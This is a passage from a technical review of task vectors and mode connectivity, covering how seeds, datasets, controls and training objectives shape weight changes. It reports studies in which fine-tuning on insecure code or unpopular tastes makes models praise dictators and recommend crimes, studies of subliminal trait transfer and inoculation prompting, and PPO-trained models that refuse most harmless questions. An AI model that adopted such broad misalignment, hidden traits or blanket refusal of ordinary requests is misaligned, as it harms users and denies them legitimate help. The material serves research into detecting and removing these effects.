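For this reason, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) calls two models connected "up to permutation" if some reordering g of the second model's units makes B(θ_A, gθ_B) close to zero. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such a reordering generally exists for networks trained from different random starts. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the first successful demonstration needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own image classifiers of ordinary and double width, large barriers remained after reordering.

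Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have more symmetries than this. One can reorder their attention heads, rotate the space through which layers pass information, or change the matrices inside a head in ways that cancel out. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) used these symmetries to connect independently pre-trained language models from the open Pythia family. On WikiText, the barrier between two models with 160 million parameters was 6.28, which makes perplexity about 530 times as high as the average of the two models' losses would give.

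Choosing the transformations that made the weights most alike reduced the barrier only to 6.04. Li and Shen then optimised the transformations of both models to lower the loss along the line between their weights. This reduced the barrier to 0.18, equivalent to a 20% rise in perplexity. For models with a billion parameters, the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. But it stayed much higher between versions of OLMo-7B, another open model, than between Pythia models of similar size.

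None of these transformations changes what either model does, yet they can remove nearly all of the barrier. Failing to find a suitable transformation doesn't prove that two models can't be connected. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have their units in the same order, so this is less of a problem for task vectors than for separately trained models.

### BERT classifiers with different shortcuts

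Juneja and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint aren't always connected. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned to classify text. The models for each task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of the final classification layer.

The main task was MNLI, in which a model predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first. Many models use a shortcut and predict that the second sentence follows if it contains the same words as the first. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. For instance, "the dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "the cat scared the dog", although the words match.

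Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that were most accurate on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that were least accurate. Models within each group were well connected on MNLI, but lines between the groups crossed barriers. They then measured the convexity gap between every pair of 100 MNLI models and automatically sorted the models into two clusters. They did the same for 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 trained to judge whether an English sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

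| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, reordered words | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Correlation with labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | Correlation with labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI clusters were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples but very different on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller cluster treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. Models in the larger cluster paid more attention to grammar, but they tended to use another shortcut, assuming that any grammatical part of a true sentence is also true. They still got about 70% of the word-overlap examples wrong, so they probably hadn't learned the intended concept.

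Further training usually did not move a model to the other cluster. In the QQP runs, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, while those near the middle of either cluster moved further into it. The convexity gap was a better guide to behaviour than the barrier alone. Its clusters had a correlation of −0.65 with HANS accuracy, even when Juneja and colleagues used a reduced sample, compared with −0.49 for the barrier.

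The other two tasks give weaker support. The difference on PAWS-QQP was small, and ordinary QQP scores separated the clusters more clearly than the diagnostic scores did. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model. Plain distance between the weights also predicted behaviour well on MNLI and QQP, so the barrier may not have been the feature that mattered.

The clusters also depended on how the models were trained. Fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size but did not form clear clusters. When the experimenters trained BERT's classification layer alone before training the rest, most of the clustering disappeared.

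These results undermine the assumption that fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the same data produces essentially the same model. If a harmfulness dataset allows two strategies, such as judging the request and matching alarming words, different seeds could produce task vectors for different strategies. Test scores on data where both strategies work would not reveal the difference.

### Mechanisms as shared invariances

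Juneja and colleagues inferred strategies from existing diagnostic sets. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a mechanism more generally and builds the alternative mechanisms into the data. It treats each input as generated from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and the background behind it. A model is invariant to an attribute if randomising that attribute does not change the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes. By this definition, a classifier that uses shape and one that uses background are dissimilar, even if both label every training image correctly.

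The definition concerns behaviour under controlled changes, so it does not require the models to have the same internal circuits. It also distinguishes models only by the attributes listed. To apply it to harmful text, someone would have to decide which attributes to list and then find a way to vary harmfulness while keeping topic, tone and format fixed.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and made its position depend on the class. ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on these pictures relied on the box, which was easier to learn than the object, while classifiers trained on the original pictures ignored it. The researchers found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of model but no straight ones, even after reordering units. When the researchers randomised the box or the picture, the curved paths no longer had low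 loss.

They next fine-tuned the box-reliant models on pictures without boxes, for 100 passes through the data. With small and medium learning rates, the new models generally stayed linearly connected to the old ones and kept relying on the box when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the old and new models, and the new models stopped relying on the box. The same pattern held in another architecture and on two more datasets with planted cues.

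Lubana and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. One term in its objective raises the loss along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights, and another pushes the model to represent pictures internally the same way with and without the cue. The table gives accuracy for models trained on data with boxes in 60% of the pictures, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean pictures. In the last column, a picture from another class replaces the original but the box stays, so a model that ignores the box should score about 10% or less.

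| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Both added terms | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| Without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

The last two columns show that the model still follows the box after ordinary fine-tuning, even though it appears successful on clean pictures. The term that aligns representations accounted for much of the improvement here. On CIFAR-100, the barrier term mattered more. Without it, accuracy with random cues fell from 36.4% to 17.5%. Used alone, however, the barrier term could make a model different from the original without making it ignore the cue. On a third dataset, some models trained this way learned to predict against the cue, scoring 71.3% without it and 20.1% when it was correct.

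The paper states two propositions and a conjecture. Proposition 1 is that a model invariant to two attributes separately is invariant to both together. Proposition 2, which follows from an earlier theorem, is that in a large enough network, some continuous low-loss path, not necessarily straight, joins any two models that fit the data, even if their mechanisms differ. Conjecture 1 is unproven but matters most here. It is that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path exists between them, even after allowing for symmetries.

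Lubana and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the conjecture, for networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of units can connect them linearly. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism, so the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem would be more useful for inferring a shared mechanism from flat loss along the line between two models, because it implies that connected models cannot rely on attributes of different complexity. It does not rule out connected models that rely on different but equally complex attributes. Lubana and colleagues argue that this case is unlikely in practice, because a model trained on data with several equally simple cues would learn all of them.

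### From a flat line to a concept

The two-feature model is an example of the case they set aside. The harm detector (1, 0) and the list detector (0, 1) both fit its training data perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them. The barrier and the convexity gap are therefore both zero, even though the harm detector is invariant to format and the list detector is invariant to harm.

Training on harmful lists teaches both features, as Lubana and colleagues would predict, and gives (0.5, 0.5). A second run on examples that teach only harm would give (1, 0). The loss is also flat along the line between these two models, yet their invariances differ because only the second ignores format. Researchers often compare runs on different datasets, so they cannot assume that every run learned the same cues. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models of this kind are an exception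 to their account.

The result also depends on the data used to measure the loss. On harmful prose, with a target score of 1, the loss is 0 for the harm detector and 0.5 for the list detector. The barrier formula still gives zero, because the loss at the midpoint is 0.125, below the weighted average of 0.25. The list detector's failure shows up only in the difference between the end losses. Juneja and colleagues saw the opposite pattern on lines between models that did well on HANS and models that did badly. The loss peaked on MNLI without a matching peak on HANS.

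An average can also hide changes in rare behaviour. If one evaluation example in a thousand is a harmful request, and the loss on those examples rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002. Behaviour can change even when the loss on its own test set stays flat, since two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of the examples. *Altair-Nidhogg* therefore records, separately from accuracy, the share of decisions that change along each line.

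A path with low loss on one dataset can still pass through models that behave worse on another. Juneja and colleagues built curved paths between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly, keeping the MNLI loss nearly constant. The loss on HANS rose to a peak along these paths. Although the paths weren't linear, they show that models can have almost the same loss on one dataset while relying on shortcuts to very different degrees.

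A barrier is somewhat more informative than a flat line, but it can have causes other than a difference in strategy. RoBERTa models had barriers between them but did not fall into clear behavioural groups. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, two training algorithms can reach separate regions of zero loss with a barrier between them. A researcher who finds a barrier between the models corresponding to two task vectors should check for differences in optimiser and in the ordering of units, then test the models on inputs where the suspected strategies give different answers.

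If two models do share every mechanism, however, the vector between them would be a poor candidate for a concept, because adding it would not change which attributes the model uses. Kiss and colleagues provide an example with image classifiers that differed only in random seed. They reordered the units of models 16 times the usual width, then moved each model a tenth of the way towards a model with a different seed. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average.

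Moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect. Keeping the size of every weight's change but flipping the sign of about half of them at random did not help either. The direction between two seeds therefore had an effect that the random controls lacked, but there was no concept for it to represent, since both runs had the same data and objective.

Connectivity can still help test a concept vector if the loss is measured on behaviour that the vector should not change. For example, a flat loss on ordinary prose along a harmlessness vector would suggest that the edit does little general damage. Showing that the vector affects harmlessness would also require measuring how harmless the model's behaviour is along the vector.

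### Do features interpolate as well?

Loss is a single number, so Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked for a more detailed kind of connectivity. They compared the activations inside a blended model with a blend of the original models' activations. Two models have cross-task linearity if, at every layer ℓ,

f^(ℓ)(αθ_i + (1 − α)θ_j) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θ_i) + (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θ_j),

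for every α from 0 to 1. The models can come from different tasks. Linear mode connectivity usually fails to apply there, because a model trained on one dataset may do badly on the other.

When the output interpolates exactly between two models and their losses are equal, there cannot be a loss barrier on the line between them. Standard loss functions are convex in the output, so the loss of an average of two outputs is at most the average of their losses. Cross-task linearity is therefore a stronger property than linear mode connectivity under these conditions.

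Zhou and colleagues tested small image networks, larger image models and the text-to-text model T5. In the later layers, which they mainly report, the blended model's activations had nearly the same direction and length as the blended activations. In the larger models, the pattern also held after adding two task vectors or subtracting one. For subtraction, the base model's activations should lie halfway between those of the models at scales λ and −λ.

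The neuron with output 6 + 3α − 3α² shows what a failure would look like. Its output is 6.72 at a scale of 0.4 and 4.32 at −0.4. These average to 5.52, but its output at a scale of 0 is 6.

Adding task vectors may then work partly because the combined model averages the information in two sets of activations. Zhou and colleagues tested this by inserting averaged activations from two edited image models into the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model could then do both tasks, but it could do only one when they inserted activations from a single edited model. This is better evidence of how task arithmetic works than a low loss would be, because it identifies what input the later layers need.

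Cross-task linearity is not evidence that a task vector represents one concept. Varying the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference to it, while longer pre-training, and fine-tuning data closer to the pre-training data, strengthened it. Because it holds about equally for related and unrelated tasks, it cannot be used to tell whether two vectors share a concept. The two-feature model satisfies it exactly, despite having a confound.

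Zhou and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuned networks behave approximately like linear maps from weights to features. Replacing an exactly linear network with its first-order expansion would not reduce its accuracy, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the same replacement greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy, so the approximation's errors must be large enough to matter. Zhou and colleagues also derive a form of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity, assuming that this property carries over from one pair of models to another. Their result splits the output into a sum of parts but doesn't guarantee that each part is zero on other tasks' inputs, so the weight change for one task could still affect the output on another.

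Most of this evidence is only distantly related to how modern chatbots behave. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes existing experiments on mode connectivity as largely confined to classifiers, and extends them to an image generator and a small model that matches images with text, using curved paths. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* covers language models, but only ones with 30 to 50 million parameters. Li and Shen study models with billions of parameters, but they measure loss and perplexity, which can't distinguish two models that refuse harmful requests for different reasons.

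Developers nevertheless use connectivity to justify mixing much larger models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* cites it as the reason a blend of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model should behave well. A closer equivalent of the BERT experiment would be to fine-tune many copies of a current language model on the same harmlessness data with different seeds, measure the convexity gaps between them, and test each copy on politely worded harmful requests and harmless requests that contain alarming words.

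## How the dataset shapes the vector

Training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different strategies, but every strategy has to fit the dataset. Several strategies fit a dataset of harmful answers. A model that gets better at predicting such answers may have become more willing to cause harm, or it may just have learned to answer requests it used to refuse. Either way, it has also learned the answers' topics, format, length and tone. The task vector contains all of these changes. A control dataset can reveal or remove only the changes that both datasets produce.

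### Insecure code and its educational version

Nadaf recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked out and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

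When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code in the two datasets is nearly identical, so its topic, format and length cannot explain the difference. In the original dataset, users ask for working code and receive a hidden vulnerability, whereas in the security-course dataset they ask for the vulnerability, so the assistant is honest and obedient as well as harmless. The bad code alone therefore wasn't responsible for the misbehaviour, but the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

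Training data need not be harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. The vector from the unpopular-tastes run would raise a misalignment score, so a purely behavioural test would support calling it a misalignment vector.

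### What else a harmful dataset contains

Format can matter as much as content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the substance of the answers. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the assistant writes one that returns the sentence about recorder solos. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

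Format also had more influence than subject on the misalignment directions that Li and colleagues extracted from activations. In Qwen, the directions for the same medical advice in two formats had a cosine similarity of 0.46, while the directions for medical advice and unpopular tastes, both in conversational form, had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

The kind of task also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, across subjects, models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than models trained on misaligned critiques did. The subject of the test prompts made relatively little difference.

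Training on good answers can cause some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to bad ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers were presumably sound, so part of the effect probably came from something the two datasets shared, such as the style of forum replies. Only the difference between the two runs is therefore evidence about the effect of bad answers.

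A tendency to answer instead of refusing is especially hard to separate from a tendency to write harmful content, because a dataset of harmful answers contains no refusals. A model can lower its loss on such data by learning not to refuse, without changing what it writes when it does answer. Comparing harmful answers with refusals makes the problem worse, because they differ both in whether the request is answered and in whether the text is harmful.

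A related confound appears when the bad examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated exposure to harmful text from an invitation to continue the assistant's earlier behaviour. Framing the examples as behaviour to continue raised broad misalignment in one Gemini model by 30 to 32 percentage points. Controls with the same format and length showed that harmful content was necessary but not sufficient for this effect. The framing made no difference in several other models, so the size of the confound depends on the model.

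### What each control removes

| Control | What it removes | What it can leave in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: the same requests, with answers that differ in one intended respect | Topic, format and the habit of answering | Anything that always accompanies the intended difference, such as tone |
| Swapped labels: the same pairs of answers, with the preference reversed | Changes that both runs share, such as adapting to the dataset's general style | Every other difference between preferred and rejected answers, including length |
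| Benign answers in the same format | Format and the habit of answering | Topic, if the benign answers are about something else |
| Shuffled prompts: the same answers attached to the wrong requests | The vocabulary, length and style of the answers | Anything that depends on the answer fitting the request, including ordinary relevance |
| Several unrelated domains | Topic | Any format or tone that the domains share |

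An experimenter can compare a control's effects with those of the original data, subtract the control's vector, or mix its examples into the original training run. Subtracting and mixing can give different results, as in the two-feature model of harm and list format.

### How much of a control to subtract

Training the two-feature model on harmful lists gave the vector (0.5, 0.5), which responds as much to the list format as to harm. A control run on harmless lists, also with a target score of 1, has only the list feature to work with, so it learns (0, 1). Subtracting the whole control gives

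(0.5, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (0.5, −0.5),

which replaces the confound with its opposite. Adding this vector to the base model lowers the score of a harmless list to −0.5 and leaves the score of a harmful list at 0. Subtracting half of the control gives

(0.5, 0.5) − ½(0, 1) = (0.5, 0),

which responds only to harm. At a scale of 2, it is the pure harm detector, (1, 0).

Subtracting the whole control removes too much because the two runs learned the list feature to different degrees. In the run on harmful lists, each feature contributed half of the target score, but in the control the list feature supplied all of it. Finding the right fraction to subtract, β, requires testing on harmless lists. The corrected vector should leave their score unchanged, so 0.5 − β = 0, which gives β = 0.5. In a large model, different features may need different fractions, in which case no single β would be right for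 all of them.

Projection gives the same answer here. It removes ½(0, 1), the component of the original vector along the control. But this works only if the control doesn't contain the concept. Suppose some of the control's lists were harmful and its vector were (0.6, 0.8). Projection would then remove 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leave (0.08, −0.06), so most of the harm feature would disappear along with the list feature.

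Swapping the labels doesn't help in this model. Training on harmful lists with a target of −1 gives (−0.5, −0.5), so the contrastive weight difference is (1, 1), which has the same mixture of features at twice the length. More varied data does help. Training one model on harmful lists and harmful prose together gives (1, 0). Training a separate model on each dataset gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and their average, (0.75, 0.25), still responds to lists. Mixing the data works better because one set of weights has to fit all the examples.

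Sheng, Tan and colleagues (*When Prompts Interact*, 2026) tried to remove known confounds from text classifiers. They used GPT-2 with a soft prompt, which is 100 trainable vectors placed before the text, and did their arithmetic on those vectors instead of the full weights. A second attribute was correlated with the label in the training data, and they reversed this correlation for the hardest test.

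On Civil Comments, subtracting a separately trained vector for the confound gave a score of 0.534, where guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Training the confound's vector in a linearised model, starting from the solution for the main task, raised the score to 0.788. When the training correlation was reversed, the improvement was smaller, from 0.706 to 0.751. On MIMIC, a collection of clinical text, the linearised method scored only 0.443 under the first training correlation. Sheng and colleagues always tuned how much of the confound's vector to subtract using data labelled for the confound, which is possible only for confounds that someone has already identified.

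### The first training step

Nadaf's comparison of first training steps with a misalignment gradient in Qwen2.5-14B shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of control. The gradient is that of the model's preference for misaligned answers,

M(θ) = average over questions of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)],

measured on answers of similar length that a judge model had classified. With Adam, the optimiser he used, the first step of fine-tuning moves every weight by almost the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it points along −sign(∇L), where L is the loss on 64 training examples.

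| First step on | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Educational version of the same code | 0.0178 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with shuffled prompts | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

The cosine with the misalignment direction is about 6,600 times as large for insecure code as for a random direction, and about 8,000 times as large for harmless chat. Every text dataset tested beat the random baseline by a wide margin, so beating it is not evidence of an effect specific to harmful data.

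Nadaf does not know why every text dataset produces a vector that points this way. In another experiment, he measured the model's usual aligned answers separately and found that they had become more likely, which counts against the explanation that any training makes them less likely. The result for shuffled prompts is also a reason for caution, because shuffling raised the cosine even though it breaks the connection between a request and its insecure answer.

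The comparison with educational code is more informative because both datasets contain the same answers. Insecure code had a consistent advantage, but only about 7% of the value the two datasets had in common. Ordinary secure code fell between them and did not differ reliably from educational code.

Nadaf continued both runs for 375 steps. Insecure code raised M by 39.5 on average and educational code raised it by 35.0, so the control reproduced almost nine tenths of the change. The first-step measurements predicted which test questions would change most, with correlations of nearly 0.8. But measurements from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other almost as well, so these correlations mostly reflect how easily the model's answers to each question change.

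The model's own answers did not show the expected contrast. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The rate was between 1.8% and 5.2% after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on educational code. Nadaf relies on M because misalignment was rare in this model and the judge used only about ten different scores. Such coarse scoring could easily miss a small difference, so these rates don't disprove the effect on M. But they are no evidence that the framing of the code made this model behave better.

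Nadaf also needed a benign control when training on bad data from four domains at once. The bad mixture raised the average log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, but a benign mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2. The difference was much clearer in the judge's ratings, with 26.9% of answers rated misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the benign one. Either measure can therefore miss a difference that the other detects.

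The same experiment compared training on all four domains together with adding four separately trained vectors, one for each domain. Adding the vectors raised the log-probability by 115.6, less than training on the combined data did. When Nadaf used the full preference M, which also counts the aligned answers, the order reversed. The two methods clearly differ, but which one produces more misalignment depends on the measure.

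### Shared and unique parts of a vector

Damirchi and colleagues use a collection of other task vectors as their control. In each layer, they find the directions in which each vector can change the layer's output, then measure the angles between the directions of different vectors. They treat a direction as shared if the squared cosine of the angle is above 0.85 (an angle of less than about 23 degrees). They then remove the shared directions and treat what remains as the vector's unique part.

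Damirchi and colleagues subtracted only the unique part of their toxic vector, which lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 79.1 to 32.1. They describe this as 47% less toxicity, but it is a drop of 47 points, or 59% of the original score. They used seven other fine-tuned models as controls. With only two, subtraction damaged the model's general abilities more, which suggests that a small set of controls leaves many confounds in the unique part.

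The concept can be in either part, and the split doesn't show which. In the toxicity experiment it was in the unique part, because the controls had nothing to do with toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues also split vectors from two sets of digit images. There, the shared part improved the recognition of traffic signs more than either complete vector did, while the unique parts had little effect. One could therefore isolate harm by finding what harmful datasets from several domains share, then removing whatever they also share with benign datasets. A benign dataset that contained some harm would spoil the result, as in the projection example.

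Robots allow a cleaner matched pair, because an experimenter can move a camera while keeping the task the same. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, wanted to adapt a robot-control model to new camera positions using one demonstration per scene. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations mostly taught the model the demonstrated tasks, and its average success on 40 simulated tasks fell from 54.5% to 31.5%. They therefore trained another copy on the same tasks seen from the original position and subtracted its weight change:

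δ = τ(task, new camera) − τ(task, original camera).

Adding this difference to the original model at a scale of 0.8 raised average success to 78.1%. Filtering out poorly aligned components and scaling down unreliable layers added only one more percentage point. On a real robot arm, the full method used a demonstration of stacking a cube from the new viewpoint to raise average success on five tasks from 43.3% to 81.7%. Subtracting the whole control works here, presumably because both runs learn the task to about the same degree, unlike the runs on harmful and harmless lists.

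Kang and colleagues also argue that the task and the setting each add their own contribution to the weights. They estimated each of 16 weight changes, from four tasks in four settings, by adding the average for its task to the average for its setting and subtracting the overall average. These estimates aligned with the real changes better than any of the averages alone. But each weight change is included in the averages used to estimate it, and makes up ¼ + ¼ − 1/16, or 44%, of its own estimate. Some of the agreement is therefore automatic. Success on tasks without a demonstration is better evidence that the subtraction isolated the new viewpoint.

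### Traits that the data do not mention

A control that matches the visible content of a dataset can still miss a confound. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from a dataset whose examples never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues sequences of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains other text, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is sometimes cats.

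The confound is the teacher model that generated the data, because the vector may also capture a trait of that teacher. Someone who inspected this dataset would probably call the result a vector for continuing number sequences. If the same teacher also produced the control dataset, subtracting the control could remove the trait without anyone noticing it was there.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect weakens when the system prompt, the text that introduces the assistant before a conversation, changes between training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, using its standard system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same prompt at testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The student's share fell to 12.9% with no system prompt and to 19.9% with a prompt that introduced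 the assistant as ChatGPT.

In similar experiments with cats and eagles, applying the weight change only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else did not. Describing these vectors as a preference for an animal would therefore omit the preference's dependence on that word.

The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, so it may not be a common problem for full task vectors. But the random seed for generating the numbers affected the result much more than the training seed did, so two datasets made with the same instructions can produce vectors with different effects. An experimenter who repeats only the training may not discover this. The chemistry answers from Stack Exchange contain no hidden signal from a teacher model, because people wrote them.

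### The same answers under another prompt

Changing the prompts in a dataset can change what a model learns from the same answers. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. This time the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without them.

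This technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues suggest that it works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so there is less pressure for the model to change generally. Similarly, in the two-feature model, an example that the model already scores correctly does not change the weights. If a prompt already makes the model write Spanish, the Spanish words contribute little to the loss, and the model mostly has the capitals left to learn. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the instruction to speak Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals.

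The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks, or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For insecure code, a similar instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code did not help, so the meaning of the prompt mattered. Tan and colleagues think the educational version of the insecure code works in the same way.

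Nadaf's measurement of the first training step is consistent with this. An instruction that made the bad code unsurprising reduced the step's movement towards misaligned answers by slightly more than the difference in movement between insecure and educational code. A scrambled instruction of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not check whether the reduction lasted to the end of training.

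Inoculation may leave the trait in the vector but make its expression depend on the prompt. When Tan and colleagues told inoculated models at test time that they write insecure code, broad misalignment could return, even though the training prompts had not included that statement. Tests without a system prompt would miss this, just as they would miss most of the preference for wolves.

Using inoculation to remove a confound requires no second dataset. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested this on restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all other reviews had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Naming a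 different feature, such as food, worked much less well.

They also trained a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training instructions to write a mean or harassing reply made the model less toxic when they tested it without the instruction, and its replies became slightly more persuasive. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on a model that learned to agree with users' solutions to math problems, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

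## How the training objective and the run shape the vector

A control dataset can remove only the parts of the vector that come from the data. Two developers could train the same model on the same comparisons of harmful and harmless answers and still get different vectors because one used DPO and the other PPO, or they chose different learning rates or random seeds. If a vector represents harmlessness, these choices should affect it less than the choice of concept does. Liang and colleagues tried both DPO and PPO in the Preference Vector study, and these choices sometimes mattered more than the choice of concept.

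### The same two vectors from DPO and PPO

Liang and colleagues made a second set of helpful and harmless vectors with PPO instead of DPO, and again added both to the base model at scale 1. To check whether the models were too cautious, they asked each one 817 harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

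| Model and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 1.888 | 5.475 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 0.263 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 0.317 | 3.110 | 0.825 |

In both Llama models, the PPO vectors scored higher on the two qualities they are named after, but the resulting models refused to answer most ordinary questions. Choosing vectors by the first two columns alone would favour PPO and produce a much less useful assistant.

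PPO alone probably doesn't explain the refusals. Liang and colleagues used Reward Soup as one comparison method. It averages a PPO model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, and its refusal score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.189. Reward Soup applies each weight change at half strength and subtracts nothing, so the extra refusals may come from subtracting the opposite models or from the larger total step.

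The two recipes differed in more than the objective. The PPO runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times that of the DPO runs, and made one pass through the data instead of two. PPO trained the model on answers it wrote during the run, whereas DPO used the answers in the dataset. The PPO settings also give a weight of 16 to an additional loss, which in such training usually rewards the model for imitating a fixed set of reference texts. That loss would be the same whether the run trained the model towards harmlessness or away from it.

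### What changed between seeds

Liang and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds and averaged the cosine similarity over the pairs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Vector | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Towards helpfulness | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Away from helpfulness | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Helpfulness difference | 0.999 | 0.257 |
| Towards harmlessness | 0.998 | 0.896 |
| Away from harmlessness | 0.998 | 0.877 |
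| Harmlessness difference | 0.999 | 0.208 |

Two harmlessness vectors from PPO runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.208. The DPO vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had a cosine similarity of 0.396 in the same model, so two DPO vectors for different concepts were more similar than two PPO vectors for the same concept.

The appendix describes the DPO vectors as consistent "across different training initializations" but doesn't specify what the seed changed. The DPO runs all started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, and DPO adds no new layers with random weights, so the seed may have changed little except the order of the examples. With PPO, the seed would also change which answers the model sampled, and therefore the data it learned from. The cosine of 0.999 shows that small variations between DPO runs on the same comparisons barely change the vector, but not that comparisons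 from other raters or on other subjects would produce the same one.

Liang and colleagues also analyse the DPO vectors from the three seeds together and find that a single eigenvalue dominates. They take this as further evidence of a well-defined direction, but it adds no evidence beyond the pairwise cosines of 0.999, because three vectors of length 1 with those cosines must have eigenvalues of 2.998, 0.001 and 0.001.

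### How agreement can hide an unstable contrast

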